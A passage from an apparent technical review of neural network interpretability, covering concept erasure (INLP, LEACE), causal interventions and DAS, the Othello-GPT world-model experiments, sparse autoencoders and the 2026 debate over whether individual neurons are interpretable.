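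Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy, random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
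| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Word accuracy was about 94% before any removal. A probe finds the start of a phrase more easily than a grammatical relation, but removing information about phrase boundaries did not reduce word accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the loss in word accuracy after removal.

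The row for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it looks, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions at random is nearly as destructive as removing the information about grammatical relations. The result for phrase boundaries depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in these runs. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, slightly more than removing random directions did.

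### Erasing less: LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated projections with a single formula. It rests on a theorem: no linear classifier can do better than ignoring the vectors, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same mean vector. One direction of the proof is short. A linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if each vector were replaced by the mean of its class, and if the means coincide, nothing is left to tell the classes apart. An eraser therefore only has to make the means equal, and the one that does so with the least change to the vectors is

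$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

$W$ rescales the centred data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The result is the part to subtract from $x$. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that, for a concept with two values, this removes at most one direction of the rescaled data.

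In a repeat of amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. The conclusion also changed, because INLP did the most damage when applied at layer 6, while LEACE did only mild damage up to layer 8 and the most at layer 11. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) confirms that INLP is imprecise. Random projections hurt the model more than INLP did in two of three cases, but never more than LEACE did, or mean projection, a simpler method that removes the differences between class means.

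Unlike INLP, LEACE changes representations little enough to be applied at every layer. In the 2023 language model LLaMA 7B, using it to erase linear part-of-speech information at every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. An earlier method, which does not adjust for correlations between dimensions, raised it to 3.24. Using only that method would therefore overestimate how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

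Making two groups' means equal does not remove every trace of a concept. Suppose that after erasure one group scores −1, −1 and 2 along some direction and the other scores 0, 0 and 0. Both average 0, yet the second group's member scores higher in two-thirds of the pairs between groups, for an AUROC of 0.67. Erasure can also work across a whole dataset but fail within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a set of biographies where a linear classifier cannot predict gender overall, but gender remains predictable among the nurses.

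### Why removal is hard to interpret

If removing a property doesn't change the output, the network may still use that property. It may hold a second copy elsewhere or read a nonlinear trace that the eraser missed. It may also have used the property in an earlier layer, which is how Elazar and colleagues explain the result for phrase boundaries.

A changed output is also ambiguous, because the erasure may have destroyed something besides its target. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that a probe puts weight on other features even under conditions as favourable as possible for learning only the concept's own. Removing the probe's direction then damages those other features too. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the erased labels back to the model and retraining its final step. Word-prediction accuracy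 returned to at least 92.7% for five of the six properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both problems in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* BERT had to choose the verb in sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They changed the subject's grammatical number in BERT's activations and checked the result with separately trained probes. Completeness is how fully the subject's number changed. Selectivity, used here in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's, is how well the change preserved the other noun's number. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. The results below show each method at its most reliable setting in the last layer.

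| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it pushes the activation to the other side of their boundaries, so that singular becomes plural, instead of deleting the information they detect. Canby and colleagues think removal does badly because it produces activations that correspond to no possible sentence, since English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural. The probes used to measure completeness were not trained on such activations either, which may lower the score. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear replacements were the most reliable. In this comparison, which covers one small model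 and one grammatical task, replacing a property worked better than erasing it.

### Replacement: patching and interchange interventions

The cleanest replacement for an activation is one the network itself computed on another input. In activation patching, researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, then rerun it on the base input with an activation copied from the same place in the source run. If the output moves towards the source's output, the copied activation carried information that the network uses.

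An interchange intervention tests a prediction about how changing an activation will change the network's output. Researchers first write down an algorithm that the network might be following, such as "find the subject's number, then choose the verb form to match". They then copy the activation that supposedly holds the subject's number from the network's run on "The boys with the key" into its run on "The boy with the keys". If the hypothesis is right, the verb should become plural and the rest of the sentence should stay the same. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that produce the predicted output.

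Copying a whole vector transfers everything in it, so a test of one property has to copy a smaller part. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns which part to copy. It rotates the activation space with a matrix $R$, swaps the first $k$ rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

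$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top} D R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The matrix $D$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. Gradient descent adjusts $R$, with the network's weights fixed, until the swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible.

With $k = 1$, the swap is the projection formula with a new value in place of the old one. Let the base be $(3,1)$ as before, the source $(5,1)$ and the direction $w = (1,1)$. The probe $w$ reads 4 from the base and 6 from the source. Adding $\frac{6-4}{2}(1,1)$ to the base gives $(4,2)$, from which the probe reads 6. The part at right angles to $w$ is still $(1,-1)$.

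### The Othello network

The best-known test of this kind uses a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, which flips the trapped discs to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated legal games. It learned to predict a legal next move from only a list of moves such as "E3", and its training data contained neither the board nor the rules.

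Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorizing games cannot explain this, because a version trained only on games using three of the four possible opening moves still chose illegal moves just 0.02% of the time. The network might have been tracking the board, or it might have learned many rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

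They then edited the board. To flip one disc, they changed the activation by gradient descent until the probe reported the new board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

This edit reverses the usual training of a probe. It keeps the probe $p_\theta$ fixed and changes the activation $x$ in steps of size $\alpha$ to reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The edit was repeated at each layer from a chosen layer onwards, because later layers also take in information about earlier moves that still reflects the old board. The predicted moves changed to those that are legal on the edited board, even for boards that no legal game could reach.

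*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues edited the board just by adding the probe's direction for the new state to the residual stream, which is the same operation as steering.

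To score each of 1,000 edits, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the new board and counted the moves wrongly included or omitted. With no edit, there were 2.72 errors per case. Editing by gradient descent reduced this to 0.12, and adding the linear direction reduced it to 0.10. When the edit erased a disc, which the earlier experiments had not covered, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

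Later work has mostly strengthened the result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline that places discs using only the list of moves and never flips them. The linear probe for black and white does worse than this baseline, so it gives no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven kinds of language model trained on the game all learned the board layout, with highly similar features.

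*MetaOthello* (2026) repeats the edits on transformers trained on several versions of the rules at once. Directions from a probe trained on one version edited boards in a second version almost as well as the second version's own directions, even when the two sets were only moderately similar. The similarity of two probe directions is therefore a poor guide to whether they have the same effect.

The board representation does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Editing the board representation still worked in such positions, with 0.11 errors per case, so the network seems to combine the board with shortcuts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a representation causal if it determines some aspect of the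 output, and causally complete if it determines all of it. By these definitions, Othello-GPT's board representation is causal but not causally complete.

### RAVEL and MIB

Othello has a known board to check against, but most properties of language have nothing comparable. Huang, Wu and colleagues built the benchmark RAVEL in 2024 to test whether a method can isolate one property of a thing from its others. A city, for example, has a country, a continent and a language. The method is used to find the part of the activation that holds the country, and the benchmark copies that part from the model's run on one city into its run on another. The model should then give the first city's country but still give the second city's other properties. The method fails if it selects too little to change the country, or so much that other properties change too.

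On Llama 2 7B, a version of DAS trained on both requirements together performed best. It beat methods that select individual neurons, which suggests that the model spreads these properties over many neurons.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues followed in 2025 with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Half of it tests methods for finding circuits. The other half tests methods for locating a variable from a proposed algorithm, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Each method selects a part of the model, and its score is how often the algorithm correctly predicts the model's output after interchange interventions on that part. The tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. DAS did best at locating variables. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions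 without labels, did no better than ordinary neurons.

DAS has an advantage in both benchmarks because its training optimises almost exactly what they measure. The benchmarks use new examples to rule out memorisation, but a method can still find directions that control a model even if the model doesn't normally use them.

### Subspaces that work by a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda made that objection in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A network with three hidden units is enough to show the problem. For an input $x$, the hidden vector is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The output always equals $x$, which reaches it through the third unit. The first unit also holds $x$, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second unit is dormant because it is always 0, though changing it would strongly affect the output.

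We can copy the value along $w = (1,1,0)$ from a source with $x = 5$ into a base with $x = 1$. The base vector is $(1,0,1)$ and the source vector is $(5,0,5)$, so their dot products with $w$ are 1 and 5. The swap adds $\frac{5-1}{2}(1,1,0)$ to the base vector and gives $(3,2,1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as the source's output. The direction therefore has perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, but the swap doesn't change the third unit, which normally determines the output. Instead, it uses the difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second unit, which is 0 in both original vectors.

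Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model must work out who is receiving something. Changing an MLP layer's activations along a learned direction changed the answer, but most of the effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. The toy network shows why this check works, since swapping either of the first two units alone leaves $y$ at 1. They also reported a direction in the residual stream that passed their tests, where earlier work on the model's circuit had led them to expect one.

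Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept as correct. They attributed the cases in GPT-2 to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Even if they are right about the definition, the three-unit network shows that a successful swap can mislead, and checking the parts of a direction separately takes little work. Evidence from elsewhere in the network, such as the attention heads in Othello-GPT that attend only to one player's moves, also helps show that a direction belongs to the normal computation.

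### Maps that fit any network

DAS looks for variables with a rotation, which is a linear map. A more flexible map could also find any variables that networks store nonlinearly, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions and with no limit on the map, any network can be matched to any algorithm. Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, as in Pimentel and colleagues' objection to probing, and then assign whatever values the algorithm needs. The experimenter can then credit the network with a computation that the map performs.

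Experiments on language models with random weights confirmed this. Such models cannot work out who receives something, yet nonlinear maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on that task. This problem is more serious than the objection to probing, because interventions were supposed to provide the link to the network's behaviour that probes lacked.

The usual reply to Sutter and colleagues is to limit the map before the experiment. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require it to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear maps. As with probes, repeating the search on a randomly initialised network shows how much of the accuracy the map can produce by itself. A weaker form of the original point still holds, because a successful intervention then supports a claim about the network only together with an assumption about how networks store information. That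 assumption can also lead the search to miss a real representation. A search restricted to linear maps would have missed the board in Othello-GPT if it labelled the discs black and white.

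## Which parts of a representation carry meaning?

In the experiments so far, a researcher chooses a property, such as grammatical number, and looks for it in the activations. This approach can't reveal a property that nobody thought to look for. The alternative is to divide the network's activations into parts first and then work out what each part stands for. Researchers disagree about what the parts should be. The main candidates are single neurons and directions that a second model learns from the activations. Opinion moved from neurons to learned directions around 2023 and has partly moved back in 2026.

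### Single units in image models

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how closely single units in image classifiers match concepts. They assembled a set of images with labels for more than a thousand colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Each unit in these networks looks at every position in an image, so it produces a map of activations. For unit $k$, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, enlarged each map to the size of the image $x$, and marked the region $M_k(x)$ above the threshold. If $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the overlap score is "intersection over union",

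$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

Suppose lamps cover 1,000 pixels in a set of images, a unit's active regions cover 800, and 300 pixels belong to both. The union is then 1,500 pixels, so the score is 0.2.

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. That is about 16 times the score expected from two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the images (0.0025), although two regions of equal size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. The researchers also asked people whether the labels described the image patches that activated each unit most strongly. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer they accepted only 37%, because the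 dataset had few labels for the simple patterns that those units detect.

If concepts lay along most directions in the space, any set of axes would match about as many concepts, and a match between a unit and a concept would mean little. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and reversing it before the next layer gives a network with the same outputs. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. Training had aligned many concepts with individual units, although the task did not require it.

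*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer study, reports a significant drop in a second network too. It also shows why a few striking examples are poor evidence. The images that most strongly activated one combination of units looked highly consistent, but across the whole dataset the combination overlapped with the concept less than those images suggested.

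### Sparse autoencoders

Early results for language models were much worse. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, describes two 2023 studies in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

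Superposition is a possible explanation. If it is correct, researchers should look for overlapping directions instead of neurons. They need a method for finding directions in the residual stream anyway, because it has no preferred axes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for them without labels. It has a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation $x$ has dimensions. An encoder computes how active each entry of the dictionary is, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the active entries:

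$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of entry $i$, with length 1, and $f_i$ is the entry's activation. In the basic version, training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

averaged over many activations. The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises activity, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries active. (If the directions could have any length, the SAE could evade the penalty by making them longer and the activations smaller.)

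In the earlier example of red, green and blue in two dimensions, let both matrices use the three colour directions, 120 degrees apart, with the constants at zero and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Input | $x$ | $f$ (red, green, blue) | $\hat{x}$ | Squared error | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

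The SAE recovers red exactly. When red and green appear together, it identifies the right entries, but interference between their directions makes the reconstructed vector only half as long as it should be.

The penalty also biases activations downward. For red, an activation of 0.95 gives a loss of $0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.0975$, slightly lower than the loss of 0.1 at the correct value of 1. Many newer SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest activations for each input.

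After training, researchers label an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Language models can now do this too. Researchers usually call the entries "features", but it is disputed whether an entry corresponds to something the network itself represents.

A related model, the transcoder, predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding one vector. Researchers can therefore use its dictionary in place of the MLP when they trace a circuit.

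### Dead, split and absorbed entries

Some dictionary entries are dead, meaning they never activate. ReLU outputs zero for them on every input, so small changes to their weights do not affect the loss, and training cannot revive them. When Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, about 65% of the 34 million entries in their largest dictionary were dead. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used methods designed to prevent this and reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4.

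As a dictionary grows, its entries split into more specific ones. A small dictionary might have one entry for punctuation, while a larger one has separate entries for commas, full stops and brackets. None of these entries is wrong, but the number of entries is weak evidence of how many features the network has.

Absorption is more misleading. Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 using SAE entries for a word's first letter. An entry that seems to mean "starts with S" may fail to activate on a word such as "short" because a more specific entry for "short" activates in its place.

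A small example shows how training can produce this. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for the word "short", so that "short" is (1, 1) and other S-words are (1, 0). A dictionary with these two directions represents "short" with two activations of 1, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A second dictionary replaces (0, 1) with (0.71, 0.71), which points towards "short", so it can rebuild the word with a single activation of 1.41, at a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Its encoder can keep the first entry at 0 on "short" by using the weights (1, −1), which still give 1 for every other S-word. Both dictionaries rebuild every word perfectly, but the one with the misleading entry has the lower loss.

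As a result, an inactive entry does not show that the property is absent. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the entry as an alarm, because the inputs it misses may be rare and don't appear among those that activate it most strongly.

The dictionary also depends on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, and only about 30% of the entries appeared in runs with different seeds. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found a similar problem in transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The share of entries with a close match in another run fell from 30% (about 9,800) in a dictionary of 32,000 entries to about 2% (22,000) in a dictionary of a million. The matched entries were active more often than the rest, but they made up only 14% of activations in the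 largest dictionary. Two researchers who ran the same procedure on the same network could therefore get mostly different lists of its features.

### How well do SAEs work?

Researchers usually score an SAE by how accurately it rebuilds activations for a given number of active entries. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) pointed out that apparently good scores could hide a large drop in performance. Replacing activations in a language model's residual stream with the output of one of the best SAEs of the time usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Papers tended to report the damage on a linear scale, where a rise in prediction loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first cancels out much more training.

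More accurate SAEs are not necessarily more useful, either. In 2025 Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released SAEBench, which measures SAEs in eight ways, including how well they separate concepts and whether they help remove knowledge from a model. Across more than 200 SAEs, better scores for reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably bring better results on practical tasks. The Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did slightly worse on these scores but much better at separating concepts, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. Each nested dictionary must reconstruct the activation on its own, which discourages specific entries from absorbing general ones.

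Entries that are easy to describe may also reveal little about what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and the entries had interpretability scores similar to those from trained transformers. A random network still carries information about the words in its input, and an entry that responds to a single word is easy to describe. As with probes, researchers should compare the scores with those from an untrained copy of the network.

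The strongest test of an SAE is whether it helps with a task that has a simpler solution. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) used SAE entries as inputs to probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They included conditions where a good dictionary ought to help, such as scarce data, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that SAEs did not outperform ordinary logistic regression, a linear probe.

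Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025, after trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe transferred almost perfectly to new kinds of data, while probes limited to a few SAE entries transferred clearly worse. The team had expected the SAE probes to transfer better, because a classifier built from interpretable parts should be more robust. In AxBench, another benchmark from 2025, simple methods also outperformed SAEs at detecting concepts and steering models.

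These comparisons all use concepts that the experimenters chose in advance and had labelled examples of, and an ordinary probe learns directly from such labels. SAEs should have an advantage when nobody knows what to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at DeepMind, still describes SAEs as useful for discovering the unexpected.

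Some newer designs are meant for searching a conversation for unexpected features, which is difficult partly because there are so many activations. If 50 entries are active at each of 500 tokens, somebody has to go through 25,000 activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a variant by Der, Kamath and Thompson that first averages the residual stream over all the tokens in one speaker's turn, which leaves 50 activations.

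Anthropic tested the averaged SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The top entries of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top entry of the averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged entries as a description of the turn 77% of the time. The averaged entries were worse for identifying the right turn among ten, at 74% against 95% for ordinary entries, because ordinary entries often reveal specific words. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

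### The return to neurons

If SAEs are imperfect and expensive to train, it matters whether they improve on neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as SAE entries do. In their experiments, a circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control a language model's subject-verb agreement. In another circuit, which named the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of neurons handled the individual steps, such as going from the city to the state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

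Shabalin and Piotrowski found many neurons inside the transcoders intended to replace them. A neuron in most current language models computes two weighted sums of its input, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and multiplies them after passing one through a gating function $\sigma$ that pushes most negative values towards zero:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i.$$

The neuron then adds $a_i w_i$ to the MLP's output, where $w_i$ is a fixed vector. Since $u_i$ can be negative, the neuron can either add or subtract $w_i$. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two cases as separate features, each with one input direction and one output direction.

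A neuron feature is a transcoder entry whose two directions both closely match those of a single neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7). In late layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, neuron features made up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of its activations, but they were rare in early layers. Most of the agreement between the transcoder and the MLP's local behaviour came from neuron features, and the other entries changed more between training runs.

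However, neurons don't account for everything stable in a transcoder. In the seed experiment, neuron features made up 78% of the matched entries in the smallest dictionary, but only 48% in the largest.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons for each token and corrected the result with a trained linear map. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the originals than when transcoders replaced the MLP, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. They trained the map partly on the predictions themselves, which probably helped the neurons. Even so, the result fits the evidence from SAEBench that better reconstruction does not necessarily mean a better account of what the model uses.

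Transcoders represented two-word phrases much better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 phrases, the researchers picked the neuron and the transcoder entry that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The transcoder entry was responding to the phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. Yet the neurons had a mean AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.988 at detecting the phrases, so a neuron can get a score that most probing studies would count as excellent without representing the phrase.

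### "Neural networks are already clean"

Cammarata makes the broadest case for neurons. He calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles, and estimates from preliminary audits that in Qwen3-32B:

- roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small, related offshoots;
- about 7% have two related jobs;
- about 2–4% are not yet understood.

He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

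Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on several choices. The most important is how far below a neuron's strongest activations to look. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period, so counting weak activations adds more "related" jobs. Another choice is whether two similar idioms in different languages count as one thing. The tool can also miss a neuron's job because it used only the text before each activation. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the neuron was helping to predict. Cammarata also examined smaller samples of strong activations more closely, and he puts the share without arbitrary mixtures in those samples at about 97%.

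Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same dependence on activation strength. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder entries when they judged neurons only by their strongest activations, but the neurons did noticeably worse when they sampled activations from the whole range.

The dispute over superposition is about why a single neuron responds to several things. If networks put unrelated features in the same neuron because those features rarely occur together, the combinations should be arbitrary. Cammarata argues that most of them have a traceable history, which he calls recursive generalization. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked at the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic.

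The two accounts differ on this point, and researchers can test the difference by following neurons through training. But a chain of small, reasonable steps can make almost any two things seem "related", so a convincing test needs a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as a step. It also needs a comparison with randomly chosen pairs of topics, to see how often people find a connection where there is none.

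Cammarata's evidence is strongest for the image classifier InceptionV1, which supplied the best-known examples of superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car detector whose output spread into a set of dog-detecting neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later layers to use. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination.

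He also retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, leaving its size and training data unchanged. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% are in the new version. If the same number of neurons is now enough, a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original ones were uninterpretable. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. This agrees with the earlier finding that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. These results don't rule out superposition in language models, which may have many more features to store.

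*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) studies neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons' influence comes from strong activations, which are also the easiest to interpret. The researchers also grouped each neuron's activations by which neurons caused them and which neurons they affected. Most neurons had a single group or one that greatly outweighed the others.

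Short descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison was with random text, which makes the test fairly easy because a random passage rarely mentions anything related to the neuron's description. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

### Replies and remaining disagreements

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions to Cammarata's essay collected by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed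 that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% estimate different quantities. A neuron's label describes when the neuron is active and perhaps what it contributes, but it doesn't explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

The number of neurons at work therefore matters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Both shares are well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, so their one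 model is a favourable case.

Others still regard polysemantic neurons as the norm. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) split each neuron's activations into separate meanings and describe each one. They report that polysemanticity is widespread, that methods giving each neuron a single explanation miss some of it, and that their own descriptions match the activations much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), published in the same month as Cammarata's essay, describes the need to move beyond single neurons as the field's consensus.

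Part of the disagreement comes from whether researchers look at a neuron's inputs or its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Anyone who classified the neuron by its inputs would call it polysemantic, even though its effect on the output is consistent. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

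They also found that changing a fact the model recalls usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. So even if single neurons are readable, explaining one fact can require a large group of them.

Neurons also have the practical advantage of needing no extra training or labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

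A trained probe is still the better detector for a known concept with labelled examples. Neurons seem to be a good starting point for tracing what an MLP does in the later layers, while transcoders can pick out specific phrases that no single neuron represents. The residual stream has no neurons, so the options there are still probes, dictionaries and other ways of finding directions.

### Two teams change course

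SAEs were central to the goal of breaking a network into interpretable parts and explaining its behaviour completely in terms of those parts. Two of the leading teams have since moved away from that goal.

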